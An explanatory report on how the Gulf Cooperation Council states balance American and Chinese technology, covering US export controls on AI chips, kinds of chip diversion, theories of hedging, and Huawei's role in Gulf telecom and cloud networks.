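# Gulf States between American and Chinese Technology, and the Risk of Chip Diversion

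## What are the Gulf states balancing, and what is chip diversion?

The Gulf states are the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC): Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. They rely on the United States for military protection and for the advanced chips that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on. They also trade heavily with China, and Chinese companies have built much of their digital infrastructure. Because the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, American officials worry that chips sold to the Gulf, or the computing power they supply, will end up serving Chinese users. People usually call this diversion, a word that covers several different things.

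### The six states

The council was founded at a meeting in Abu Dhabi in May 1981 and is based in Riyadh. Its members share intelligence, keep a small joint force and let one another's citizens move freely, but according to the Middle East Institute's *Gulf Cooperation Council Backgrounder* (2026), they have not achieved a single currency or a common foreign policy. Each of the six members therefore sets its own policy on Chinese networks and American chips.

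The six Gulf states had about 62.8 million people in 2025, according to the official estimate in Middle East Insurance Review's *GCC* (2026). Their combined output is $2.4 trillion and their state investment funds hold more than $5 trillion, according to Ata's Gulf News article *$2.4tn economy, $5tn in sovereign wealth*.

Saudi Arabia is by far the largest of the six Gulf states. Datosmacro's *Cooperation Council for the Arab States of the Gulf*, whose figures date from around 2022, lists its population as 32 million and its economy as $1.1 trillion, compared with 1.5 million people and $44 billion for Bahrain. But Qatar, with fewer than 3 million people and very large gas exports, had an output of about $83,500 per person, more than twice the Saudi figure. Oman's was about $25,300. Public debt was 9% of annual output in Kuwait and 118% in Bahrain. The UAE, a federation of seven emirates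 led by oil-rich Abu Dhabi, has the second-largest economy of the six. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have the most ambitious plans for AI data centres, and most of the argument over chips is about them.

All six have defence ties with Washington, though the depth varies. Bahrain has long hosted the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, and Qatar hosts the large Al Udeid air base. Saudi Arabia has been among the biggest buyers of American weapons for decades, while Oman keeps more distance and often carries messages to and from Iran. The UAE has moved closest to the United States on technology. Washington named it a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a notice from the US Commerce Department, describes the UAE as the largest American trading partner in the Middle East and values its investment in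 the United States at over $1 trillion.

### What they are balancing

The Gulf states get military bases, weapons and, more recently, chips from the United States. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* (2026) argues that the United States benefits too, because it has long valued the Gulf for oil, shipping lanes and bases, and now also values it as a place to build the physical infrastructure of AI.

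China is a leading buyer of Gulf oil and a major supplier of telecom equipment and cloud services. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that China has been building its position in the region's digital infrastructure for nearly a decade. Huawei, Alibaba and the internet company Tencent have set up data centres and supplied telecom networks in Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain. Some Gulf AI companies have since turned to American partners to get chips, but the Chinese-built systems are still running.

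The two relationships could coexist if American and Chinese technology were kept in separate facilities, but nobody can assume that they are. A Gulf cloud company may install American chips in its data centers, connect them with Chinese-made network equipment and look for customers in both countries. Washington then has to decide how much to sell. Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley write in The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* that cooperation requires the United States to share technology, and that guarding it too closely may drive Gulf governments to its adversaries' markets.

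Seven companies come up repeatedly:

- G42 is an Abu Dhabi company that works in AI, cloud computing and data analytics, as the law firm note Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* describes it.
- Core42 is G42's subsidiary for data centres and cloud services.
- MGX is an Abu Dhabi state-backed company that invests in AI.
- Humain is Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, launched in 2025.
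- Huawei is the Chinese maker of telecom equipment, which also sells cloud services and its own AI chips.
- Alibaba is the Chinese online retailer and cloud provider, and a developer of AI models.
- Nvidia is the American company that designs the most widely used AI chips.

### Why Washington controls AI chips

An AI chip performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Developers link thousands of them to train a model, which means using huge amounts of data to adjust the model's internal numbers. They need more chips to run the model afterwards. Anyone without these chips can still do research, but will struggle to train or run the largest models.

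The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, first restricted these chips in October 2022, targeting China. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS argued that models trained on the chips can help a country design and use weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. The accompanying press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), gave more specific examples: faster military decisions and logistics, radar, signals intelligence, jamming and facial recognition.

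These are the American government's own reasons, and they have critics. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill any gap that American companies left. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage, but it kept the controls. Better drafting also cannot change the fact that the same chip can serve a weapons laboratory or a hospital. BIS cannot tell good uses from bad by looking at the hardware, so it has to look at who receives the chip, and where.

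### How the system works

The controls apply to "advanced computing items", the term in US rules for chips above a certain computing power and the servers that contain them. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. In 2023 BIS added a second test, performance density, so that designers could not avoid the controls by making small chips that were powerful for their size.

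A licence is the permission that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives an exporter to send a controlled item to a named recipient. Whether the exporter needs one depends partly on the end user, the person or body that finally uses the item. This is often not the buyer, who may be a reseller or a building contractor. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send these chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company operates, as BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The requirement therefore covers exports to a Chinese firm's office in Dubai.

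BIS also sorts countries into groups that help set how strictly it treats exports to each one. Group A:5, the favoured group, includes Britain, Japan and most of NATO. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national-security concerns, D:4 those that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China. A country's group can also affect how BIS decides licence applications. Under the 2023 rules, BIS presumed it would approve sales to most D:1 and D:4 countries and refuse sales to D:5 countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of some chips to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, so China faces tight controls but not a total ban.

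US export controls can still apply after an item has left the United States. A re-export is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and it can need US permission just as the original export did. Suppose an American manufacturer gets a licence to sell servers to a bank in Kuwait, and the bank later wants to sell them to a university in Oman. Although neither party is American and the servers would not pass through the United States, the bank still has to check US rules and may have to apply to BIS. The controls similarly cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so a chip from a Taiwanese factory can fall under them.

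### Which Gulf states need licences

Exports of advanced chips to all six Gulf states needed US licences from 17 November 2023. BIS had already told Nvidia earlier that year to obtain licences for some sales to the region. Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips* quotes the company's filing, which said the requirement covered some of its A100 and H100 chips and "some countries in the Middle East" but did not name the countries. The November rule extended the requirement to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries that also belonged to a favoured group. Mayer Brown's *BIS Expands October 2022 Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing* puts the number of additional countries at 40.

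The licence requirement covered the Gulf states because they were in D:4, a country group based on missile concerns and unrelated to AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) already listed Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia in that group more than a decade earlier. BIS said it extended the requirement because of diversion through third countries, but it used the older missile list to decide which countries to cover. A country's inclusion is therefore weak evidence that chips have leaked from it.

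In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS kept enforcing the licence requirement for the older country groups, so the announcement had a limited effect on the Gulf.

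As of December 2026, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman still need licences. All five remain in group D in the Bureau of Industry and Security's current list, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. The UAE moved to A:5 in July 2026. Its government agencies, G42, Core42 and a list of American companies can now receive the chips there without a licence, but everyone else in the country still needs one.

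### Three things people call diversion

Strictly, diversion means passing a controlled item to a user or use that its export authorisation does not allow. In public debate, people also use the word for cases where no item has moved, and sometimes for cases where nobody has broken a rule. Evidence for one kind of diversion is of little use in judging the others.

Chips can physically move to China. For example, a trading company in Dubai could order 200 servers and name a university in Oman as the end user. When the servers arrive, the company could relabel them as office computers and ship them to Shenzhen. That would be an unlicensed re-export, which everybody would call diversion. Court files and shipping records could show whether this has happened through the Gulf.

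A Chinese company can also rent chips and use them over a network without ever possessing them, which is called remote access. Suppose a developer in Hangzhou opens an account with a data centre near Riyadh, sends its training data over the internet, uses 10,000 Nvidia chips for three months and downloads the finished model. An inspector who counted the chips every week would not detect this, because the chips would never leave the data centre.

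Whether that counts as diversion depends on what the licence and the rules allowed at the time. BIS asked for public comments on the risks of rented computing in October 2023, but it waited until November 2026 to adopt a general licence requirement for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes some of the agency's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements as contestable. A report that a Chinese firm used Gulf chips in 2025, for example, is therefore not enough to show that anyone committed a crime.

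Model files and technical knowledge can also leak. Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model without paying to train it. In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an Abu Dhabi laboratory copies the weights of an unreleased model, trained on American chips, and sends them to a former colleague in Beijing. She could instead explain to the colleague over dinner how her team got thousands of chips to work together.

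The AI Diffusion Rule contained a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. BIS never enforced it and has now removed it, as Morrison Foerster's lawyers note, though controls on technology for the chips themselves remain. Weights count as leaked only if their owner wanted to keep them private. Some Gulf laboratories publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a Chinese user who downloads one is not diverting anything.

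A single deal can combine these. The Hangzhou developer above rents chips and then takes the weights home. Rental worries Washington in large part because the weights can reach China within hours, while the hardware stays in the Gulf with valid paperwork.

### Timeline, 2019 to December 2026

- May 2019: The US Commerce Department puts Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell to the company without a licence.
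- October 2022: BIS imposes its first broad controls on advanced AI chips, aimed at China.
- August 2023: Nvidia discloses that it needs licences for some chip sales to the Middle East.
- November 2023: The licence requirement reaches all six Gulf states.
- September 2024: The United States designates the UAE a Major Defense Partner.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule.
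- May 2025: The Trump administration says it will not enforce that rule. In the same month the United States and the UAE agree to cooperate on AI and semiconductors.
- January 2026: BIS moves some chip exports to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.
- July 2026: BIS moves the UAE to country group A:5 and lifts the licence requirement for approved recipients there.
- November 2026: BIS brings large-scale remote access by Chinese-headquartered companies under licence and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

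## Does "hedging" explain what Gulf governments do?

Hedging, the usual name for how the Gulf states deal with Washington and Beijing, means keeping useful ties with two rival powers at once so as not to depend wholly on either. Scholars borrowed the word from finance and used it mostly for Southeast Asia before applying it to the Gulf. They have never agreed on what counts as hedging, and their definitions range from one loose enough to include all six Gulf states to one so strict that perhaps only Oman comes close.

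### Three definitions

International relations theorists long expected a small state facing a rising power either to balance against it, by arming itself or joining an opposing alliance, or to bandwagon with it, by accepting a junior role in exchange for protection or profit. Southeast Asian governments did neither when China rose, and "hedging" began as a label for what they did instead.

Goh's *Meeting the China challenge* (2005) gave the broadest definition of hedging. A state hedges when it cannot settle on balancing, bandwagoning or neutrality, and so takes a middle position to avoid openly picking a side. In practice, this meant dealing closely with China while helping American forces stay in the region.

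Kuik (2008), in *Rising Dragon, Crouching Tigers?*, defined hedging as placing bets that counteract one another, which takes more than a middle position. Some policies, such as trade, joint institutions and a little deference, bring benefits while relations are good. Others, such as defence ties with another power, limit the loss if relations turn bad. On this definition, a government is hedging only if it pursues both kinds. Singapore, for example, traded heavily with China but also offered American forces the use of its bases in 1989, when the United States looked likely to lose its own in the Philippines.

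In *Reassessing Hedging* (2015), Lim and Cooper argued that the term was being applied too broadly. Nearly every country trades with China, and if that trade doesn't weaken a country's security, it isn't evidence of the country's strategy. They limited the term to signals that make it unclear how far a state shares a great power's security interests. A state that sends such signals gives up some protection to keep some freedom of action.

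The answer depends on how hedging is defined. In *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia*, Haacke compared leading scholars' conclusions about the same countries and found that they consistently agreed only on Singapore. Kuik classed Vietnam as a heavy hedger, while Lim and Cooper said it was not hedging at all, because it kept moving towards the United States. Haacke proposed separating risks from threats, so that a state hedges against harm that may come and balances against a danger it already faces. Goh later moved towards a stricter definition too, accepting in The Asan Forum's *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers* that a treaty ally of one power cannot really hedge between two. The dispute is still open, according to Haacke and Ciorciari (2022).

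Goh's early definition of hedging would probably cover a Gulf state that hosts an American air base and buys a Chinese telecom network. Kuik would ask whether either tie protects the state if the other fails. For Lim and Cooper, the base makes the state's alignment fairly clear, and the network is just a purchase, at least until Washington objects to it. Once the United States makes chip sales depend on what else a country has installed, the Chinese contract reduces American trust. Export controls have thus turned some ordinary Gulf purchases into choices that even Lim and Cooper's strict definition covers.

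### Applying the idea to the Gulf

Gulf rulers have long practised something like hedging. In *Caught Between, Embedded Within*, Faheema (2026) recounts how ruling families in Kuwait and Qatar dealt with both the Ottoman and British empires, sometimes flying the Ottoman flag while avoiding Ottoman taxes.

The best-known modern study of Gulf hedging, a 2015 article by Guzansky, examined how the five smaller Gulf states handled Iran rather than China. It found that most of them traded and talked with Iran while relying on American forces to deter it. Oman and Qatar hedged most, while Bahrain sided too closely with Saudi Arabia to be a true case. Guzansky also wrote that hedging can end when a dominant partner loses patience and insists that its weaker ally make a sacrifice to prove which side it is on. Washington can now make that demand in exchange for access to chips.

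Later work examined Gulf ties with Asia. Samaan's *Strategic Hedging in the Arab Peninsula* argues that Gulf leaders built up Asian partnerships in case the United States withdrew from the region, and that each did so separately rather than under a common Gulf policy. Bakir and Al-Shamari's *The art of hedging* (2025) applies the term to how Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE deal with competition between the United States and China. Writing on technology tends to use the term loosely. An advocacy article in the Hamiltonian Journal treats hedging as simply seeking deals from both powers, a definition that would cover most countries with a telecom network.

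The idea of hedging was applied to Southeast Asia before the Gulf. Southeast Asian states worried about China's rise, and the American military was their insurance. Gulf states worry that the United States will leave or withhold something, and China is supposed to be the insurance. But China is poor insurance for military protection. A comment article in The National (September 2026) argued that no other outside power can offer the Gulf the same combination of security capabilities as the United States, and that Gulf states are not moving from Washington to Beijing.

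The war of 2026 tested this. The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, including Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE. The American bases were meant to deter attacks but had helped to make these states targets. Even so, Gulf governments kept their defence ties with the United States. Faheema concludes that hedging survives as a "constrained necessity", but she writes about the Gulf's position between the United States, Israel and Iran and says little about China. According to the Fiker Institute (2026), the war sped up efforts to find other partners, including through technological ties with China, while defence cooperation with the United States continued.

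"Hedging" is mostly the wrong word for Gulf governments' military policy. Qatar hosts about 10,000 American personnel at Al Udeid, and Saudi Arabia agreed a $142 billion defence deal with Washington in 2025, both unambiguous signals of alignment with the United States. The word fits technology policy better, because American supply could stop and a Chinese company could replace at least part of it.

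### Four other explanations

A government that buys from both powers may be thinking mainly about its own survival rather than hedging between them. The political scientist Steven David coined the term omnibalancing for the idea that leaders in many developing countries choose partners to counter every threat to their rule, at home as well as abroad. Bahrain fits this idea well, because a Sunni royal family governs a Shia majority there, and in 2011 Saudi Arabia sent most of the foreign troops that helped it withstand mass protests. Kuik similarly argues that ruling elites respond to China according to what strengthens their authority at home. If Gulf rulers think this way, they should be most willing to give up Chinese technology that does little for internal order or growth, and would drop a cloud contract before a police camera system.

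Gulf governments may instead be choosing suppliers on price and quality. An expert interviewed in The Diplomat's *The Gulf States in China-US Rivalry* (2021) described China as one long-term economic partner among many, alongside the European Union, Britain, India, South Korea and Japan, and suggested that it gets more attention because it is America's rival. A government that buys on price and quality would switch suppliers when it got a better offer, whatever the supplier's nationality, and would not pay extra for a second-best system just to have a backup. This explanation is easy to underrate because a cheap network looks the same from outside whether a government bought it for commercial or strategic reasons.

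A more suspicious explanation is that Gulf governments use China to get better terms from the United States. The Geopolitics' *US-Gulf Relations*, an opinion piece, complains that several American administrations let them do it. Figiaconi's *Better safe than sorry* gives the complaint some theoretical support, arguing that great powers tend to accommodate hedgers whose location or capabilities could tip a war, because losing them would be too damaging. If bargaining is the main motive, Gulf governments should talk more about Chinese alternatives before an American decision and less after a favourable one. Guzansky grants that a weak state can gain leverage by seeming ready to reconsider its position, but he thinks the leverage comes second to security against the adversary. That judgement concerned Iran and is less persuasive for China, which does not threaten the Gulf states directly as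 Iran does.

Finally, some Gulf governments may already have chosen Washington, at least on advanced computing, but kept the Chinese equipment they bought earlier because networks last for years and cost money to replace. Their new sensitive contracts would go to non-Chinese suppliers. Anyone counting Chinese installations would mistake this for hedging, because the count reflects decisions made several years ago more than current policy.

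These explanations can all be true of the same country. An interior ministry may want cameras, a telecom company may want a discount, and a state AI company may want American chips, without anyone having planned the combination.

### Why technology is harder to hedge than trade

Dealing with Chinese technology companies can put a Gulf state's access to American chips at risk, because the United States can treat a Chinese network switch or cloud tenant as a reason not to license chips for the same building. Oil sales do not conflict in this way. Selling a barrel to China does not affect the next sale to Japan, and if China stopped buying from the Gulf, both sides would lose and look for other partners.

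*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces this kind of power to the shape of whole networks, whereas older theories looked at how much each country in a pair needed the other. Money and data tend to flow through a few heavily connected hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

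A state can use a hub on its territory to monitor or exclude other countries only if it has laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies that run the hub. Through financial messaging, the system banks use to arrange transfers, the United States could do both, as long as its allies agreed. It could also monitor other countries through the internet, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that they be cut off.

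Chips, which Farrell and Newman did not study, resemble their financial case because BIS can already refuse sales and re-exports. BIS also learns from licence applications who wants the chips and for what, so Washington gains information even when it approves them. China has no comparable hold over the supply of the most advanced chips. So when a Gulf state buys from both powers, the United States can stop its AI plans and China mostly cannot.

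Scholars disagree about how long a chokepoint lasts. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work Farrell and Newman set out to challenge, expected networks to develop several hubs and unequal dependence to shrink over time. A chokepoint works only while customers have no good alternative, and each time a government uses it, customers have more reason to develop one. Chinese AI chips could become that alternative, which would support Keohane and Nye's view.

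### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented figures, that a Gulf ministry can save $100 million by choosing a Chinese network over the next-best offer. If Washington punishes the purchase, for example by delaying chip licences, the country loses $1 billion, but the ministry still keeps the saving. If p is the chance of punishment, the expected gain in millions of dollars is 100 − 1,000p, so the contract pays only if that chance is below 10%.

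The break-even chance is just the saving divided by the penalty, so it moves when either of them does:

| Case | Saving | Penalty | Contract pays if the chance of punishment is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 million | $1 billion | 10% |
| Bigger discount | $200 million | $1 billion | 20% |
| Heavier penalty | $100 million | $2 billion | 5% |
| Large AI plans at stake | $100 million | $10 billion | 1% |
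| Network already installed | $400 million | $1 billion | 40% |

In the last case, the ministry already has the Chinese network, and keeping it avoids $300 million in replacement costs on top of the original saving. That extra saving can explain, without any change of loyalty, why the same government, facing the same penalty and a 20% chance of punishment, would turn down a new Chinese network but keep an old one.

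Losing access to American chips could also be a much larger penalty for a country that has planned its economy around them than for one with no AI industry. By approving more sales, Washington gives a Gulf partner more to lose, as long as the partner still needs future shipments.

In practice, governments have to guess the chance of punishment from American politics, and a cautious ruler will stay well below the break-even point if the worst outcome threatens his security as well as his budget. The calculation also treats the state as one decision-maker. If the interior ministry gets the saving and a state AI company bears the penalty, the ministry may sign a contract that is bad for the country.

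### Differences among the six

The UAE has the most to lose, since it has tied its AI plans to American chips and won easier access to them. Jon Alterman, the interviewer in CSIS's *Hasan Alhasan*, said the UAE had seemed to draw closer to China before an AI deal aligned it more with the United States. He said Saudi Arabia had been keen on China and then became much less so. His guest, Hasan Alhasan, replied that the Gulf states share a sense that they cannot choose between a security partner and their largest oil market.

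Qatar hosts a major American base and talks to all sides, though much of the evidence for this outreach concerns Iran. Rakipoğlu's *Hedging as a Survival Strategy for Small States* describes Kuwait's military cooperation with China and Turkey as a hedge, motivated partly by concern that the United States would pull back. Oman is the least aligned with any camp, while Bahrain is closest to Washington and Riyadh. The smaller states also plan fewer large data centres, so a chip cut-off would hurt them less. By the reasoning above, they can keep Chinese suppliers longer, even if they feel no warmer towards China.

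### Signs that would tell hedging from alignment

Official statements settle little, because a hedger and an ally both praise their partnership with the United States. Conduct is better evidence, and five things are worth watching:

1. Whether a government signs new Chinese contracts for sensitive networks, clouds or data centres after it has secured American chips. A hedger does. An aligned government may keep old systems running but buys the new ones elsewhere.
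2. Whether it pays for a spare. Keeping a working set of Chinese AI chips, and staff who can use them, makes little commercial sense while better American ones are available. It makes sense as insurance. This is strong evidence but hard to find, since few governments publish such spending.
3. Whether it takes steps for Washington that are expensive to reverse, such as removing Chinese equipment that still works. A hedger prefers promises it can later drop. One such step under heavy pressure proves less than several taken without it.
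4. What happens to Chinese ties once an American deal is signed. If they continue at a cost, that suggests hedging. If they fade at once, the government was either bargaining or already aligned, and its behaviour before the next American decision should show which.
5. How it answers when Washington asks it to choose on a specific matter, such as whether a Chinese company may rent computing power. An aligned government gives a clear answer and enforces it, while a hedger delays, grants exceptions or tells each side something different.

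## How much of the Gulf's telecom and cloud infrastructure comes from Huawei?

Huawei has supplied 5G technology to at least one mobile operator in each of the six Gulf states, usually alongside its European rivals Ericsson and Nokia. Its cloud business is newer and is strongest in Saudi Arabia. It has also tried to sell AI chips in the region but had not finalized a deal by mid-2025. Operators rarely disclose how many sites each supplier equips, so Huawei's share is hard to estimate from its contracts. Many of these contracts are known only from press releases, and companies seldom announce when a deal shrinks or lapses.

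### The mobile networks

The largest Saudi operator, stc, buys from Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia and divides at least some of the work by region. In 2018 Huawei helped it build the country's first complete 5G network, from radio equipment to the core that routes data, according to TelecomLead's *STC selects Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia for 5G network*. For the main rollout a year later, Huawei (2019) announced a contract to modernise stc's wireless network and build 5G, while Nokia (2019) took the west and south, including Mecca and Medina. Ericsson also has its own region, and GDN Online's *Stc, Ericsson expand 5G partnership in Saudi Arabia* describes a 2026 agreement to add sites and capacity there. That agreement followed a five-year framework deal announced in December 2025 (Ericsson, 2025). These deals need not mean that stc is turning away from Huawei, because an operator that divides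 the country among suppliers can expand one supplier's region and leave the others as they are.

Zain's Saudi company has worked especially closely with Huawei. GSMA's *Zain KSA deploys 600MHz NR network* (2026), a case study that Zain and Huawei led, describes a new low-frequency 5G layer, which reaches further and passes through walls better. The companies wrote software together to improve reception. Zain began large-scale deployment in July 2024, starting in Riyadh, and expects national coverage in 2027–28. Mobily, the third Saudi operator, split a 2.4 billion riyal ($640 million) upgrade between Nokia, Huawei and Ericsson, according to SAMENA Council's *Mobily signs an agreement worth 2.4 Billion Riyal with mega Telecom companies*.

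In the UAE, Etisalat (now e&) and du both chose Huawei as a 5G partner, according to *The Gulf has a 5G conundrum* (Soliman, 2022). Of Qatar's two operators, Vodafone worked with Huawei, and Ooredoo with Ericsson and Nokia. But Ooredoo also operates abroad, and a group-wide deal for five 5G markets gave Huawei some role in every part of the networks, including the core. Total Telecom mentions Huawei-based 5G work in Kuwait and Oman, and lists Nokia, Ericsson and the Chinese company ZTE as Ooredoo's other suppliers.

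In the table, "not specified" means that the announcement or report did not break the work down by part of the network.

| Operator | What Huawei supplies | Date | Other 5G or network suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| stc, Saudi Arabia | Radio, transport and core in the first network; then radio modernisation and 5G construction | 2018, 2019 | Ericsson, Nokia |
| Zain, Saudi Arabia | 5G launch; jointly written radio software for the low-frequency layer | 2019, 2024 onwards | Nokia |
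| Mobily, Saudi Arabia | Part of a national upgrade, not specified | Late 2010s | Ericsson, Nokia |
| e&, UAE | 5G rollout, not specified | By 2021 | Ericsson |
| du, UAE | 5G rollout, not specified | By 2021 | None named |
| Vodafone, Qatar | 5G for the World Cup, not specified | By 2022 | None named |
| Ooredoo, Kuwait and Oman | 5G; the group-wide deal includes the core | Around 2020 | Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE |
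| stc, Kuwait | Equipment for wireless home and office broadband | 2024 | None named |
| stc, Bahrain | Joint work on 5G-Advanced, an upgrade of 5G | 2025 | None named |

The entries for Ericsson at e& and Nokia at Zain come from customer lists in RCR Wireless. IEEE ComSoc's *Kuwait stc/Huawei deploy 5G Redcap FWA in Kuwait; Huawei's 5G core wins* and RCR Wireless' *stc taps Huawei for 5G-A tech in Bahrain* cover stc's two foreign subsidiaries. The current suppliers of Batelco in Bahrain and Omantel in Oman are less clear. Oman's government has at least been open to Huawei. Its telecom regulator signed a memorandum with the company on 5G services at an event in Muscat, where officials and industry experts spoke in favour of Huawei. SAMENA Council reports that the head of the Shura Council's economy committee said there that "we will decide for ourselves what will serve us best".

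### What a supplier can see or disrupt

The security risk from a supplier depends on which part of the network it provides. Suppose a woman in Riyadh opens her banking app. Her phone encrypts the data and sends it by radio to a nearby mast, which is part of the radio access network. The base station there removes the radio encryption and passes the data on. A supplier with hidden access to the base station could copy the data, but most of it would be unreadable because banking apps, messaging services and most websites add their own encryption. The supplier could still learn which phones were nearby and how much data they were sending, and it could switch the mast off.

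The data then travels from the mast over the transport network, the fibre and microwave links that join masts to the operator's central sites. A compromised device here could record where traffic is going, delay it or drop it. The operator can protect the contents by encrypting the links with keys that the supplier doesn't hold.

The core of a mobile network is more sensitive than the radio network. It checks that callers are paying subscribers, tracks which area their phones are in, connects their calls and carries out wiretaps that the police request. Anyone who secretly controlled it could follow subscribers' movements, read their ordinary text messages and shut down service across the country. Governments worried about Huawei have therefore usually restricted the core first. Britain did so in January 2020, when it barred Huawei from the core but let operators use it for up to 35% of the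 radio network. Ooredoo went against the European trend by using Huawei in its core, as Total Telecom pointed out, and stc did the same in its 2018 network.

A fourth part, the management system, has access to all the others. Engineers use it to change settings, install updates and repair faults, often from another city or country. The company that runs a network day to day can therefore have more access than the one that sold the hardware. For example, Nokia took on management of Mobily's radio and transport network in Riyadh and other regions for three years, even though Huawei was also a Mobily supplier (Nokia, 2021).

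Cloud providers have the deepest access because their machines hold customers' data. Customers can encrypt stored files and keep the keys, but the provider's computers normally have to decrypt the data to process it.

### The American case and Huawei's reply

*Huawei, controversial in the West, is going strong in the Gulf* (El Massassi, 2021) reports that Washington accuses Huawei of close ties to the Chinese military and says Beijing could use its equipment for espionage, which Huawei denies. The legal argument rests mainly on China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The technical argument is that a Chinese engineer with access to a Gulf network for maintenance could also use that access to spy, and that a routine software update could carry malicious code. On this view, inspecting the equipment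 when it arrives offers little protection, because the supplier can change the software later.

Huawei says that no law obliges it to build back doors, that nobody has asked it to, and that it would refuse if asked. The first claim depends on how the law is interpreted. The promise to refuse is hard to rely on, because a Chinese company would have little chance of resisting China's security services in court.

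American officials accuse Huawei of espionage more confidently than the public evidence supports. In 2019 a British board that supervised testing of Huawei's products reported serious defects in the company's software engineering, which any skilled attacker might exploit. Britain's cyber security agency did not think the Chinese state had caused them. A leaked 2010 report on the Dutch operator KPN found that Huawei staff, including some in China, could have listened to customers' calls, but KPN said it had no sign that they did. Former American and Australian officials told reporters in 2021 that a Huawei update had carried malicious code into an Australian operator's network in 2012, which Huawei denied. No government has published proof that Huawei spied through a Gulf network.

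The KPN case is probably the most useful for judging the Gulf contracts, because it shows that remote maintenance can give a supplier this kind of access, even if nobody has shown that it was used. A Gulf government may reasonably answer that an American or European supplier could face similar pressure at home. It has some grounds for this, since documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers.

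American pressure creates a separate risk for Huawei's customers. In 2020 Washington cut the company off from many foreign-made chips, and British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for products Huawei made with substitute parts. Soliman writes that the campaign alarmed Gulf governments because it showed how easily the United States could disrupt a supply chain. Huawei's role in Emirati networks was also one of the obstacles to the UAE's stalled purchase of F-35 fighter jets.

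### Huawei Cloud

Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in September 2023, its thirtieth worldwide, after promising to invest $400 million in it over five years. A cloud region is a group of data centres that customers in the area rent and share. Huawei also opened its regional headquarters in Riyadh that year, just before the Saudi government was due to stop signing contracts with foreign companies that had no regional headquarters in the kingdom. Kirton and Mo quote Huawei's regional president describing the cloud as a bridge that would bring other Chinese companies to Saudi Arabia.

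The Saudi government regulates Huawei Cloud and can also buy from it. It gave Huawei Cloud a licence in 2023 and in December 2024 added the company to a framework agreement that lets government bodies buy its services directly. Huawei claims more than 1,000 customers for the Riyadh region in a company announcement on Zawya (2025). That figure doesn't show how much those customers spend or whether they store anything sensitive there.

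Figures for the wider region are just as hard to interpret. Firstpost's *Huawei opens new data centre in Riyadh* put Huawei's government-related cloud clients in West Asia at more than 200 in 2023. CSIS's *Huawei's Global Cloud Strategy* counted 70 Huawei deals worldwide with governments or state-owned companies for cloud and e-government services, about seven of them (10%) in the Middle East. Firstpost's figure is for clients, while CSIS's covers only deals that researchers could identify, so a ministry renting a little storage could be included in the first but not the second.

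Huawei's known cloud business in Kuwait is modest. In August 2022, the regulator, CITRA, gave Huawei permission to offer cloud services, according to DCPost MEA's *HUAWEI Cloud receives CITRA permission to deliver Cloud computing services in Kuwait* (2022). A local provider, KEMS Zajil, has since launched a cloud based on Huawei's software platform, but runs it from its own infrastructure in Kuwait. Huawei therefore has less direct control than it has in Riyadh, although KEMS Zajil may still depend on it for updates and support.

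Kuwait's central government IT agency has meanwhile spent heavily on Google. The Times Kuwait's *22.39 million dinars in new contracts to boost Kuwait's digital infrastructure* lists the agency's recent contracts and tenders, including 10.7 million dinars (about $35 million) for Google Cloud services and no Huawei contract. So the national regulator can welcome Huawei while the government keeps much of its own computing with an American company.

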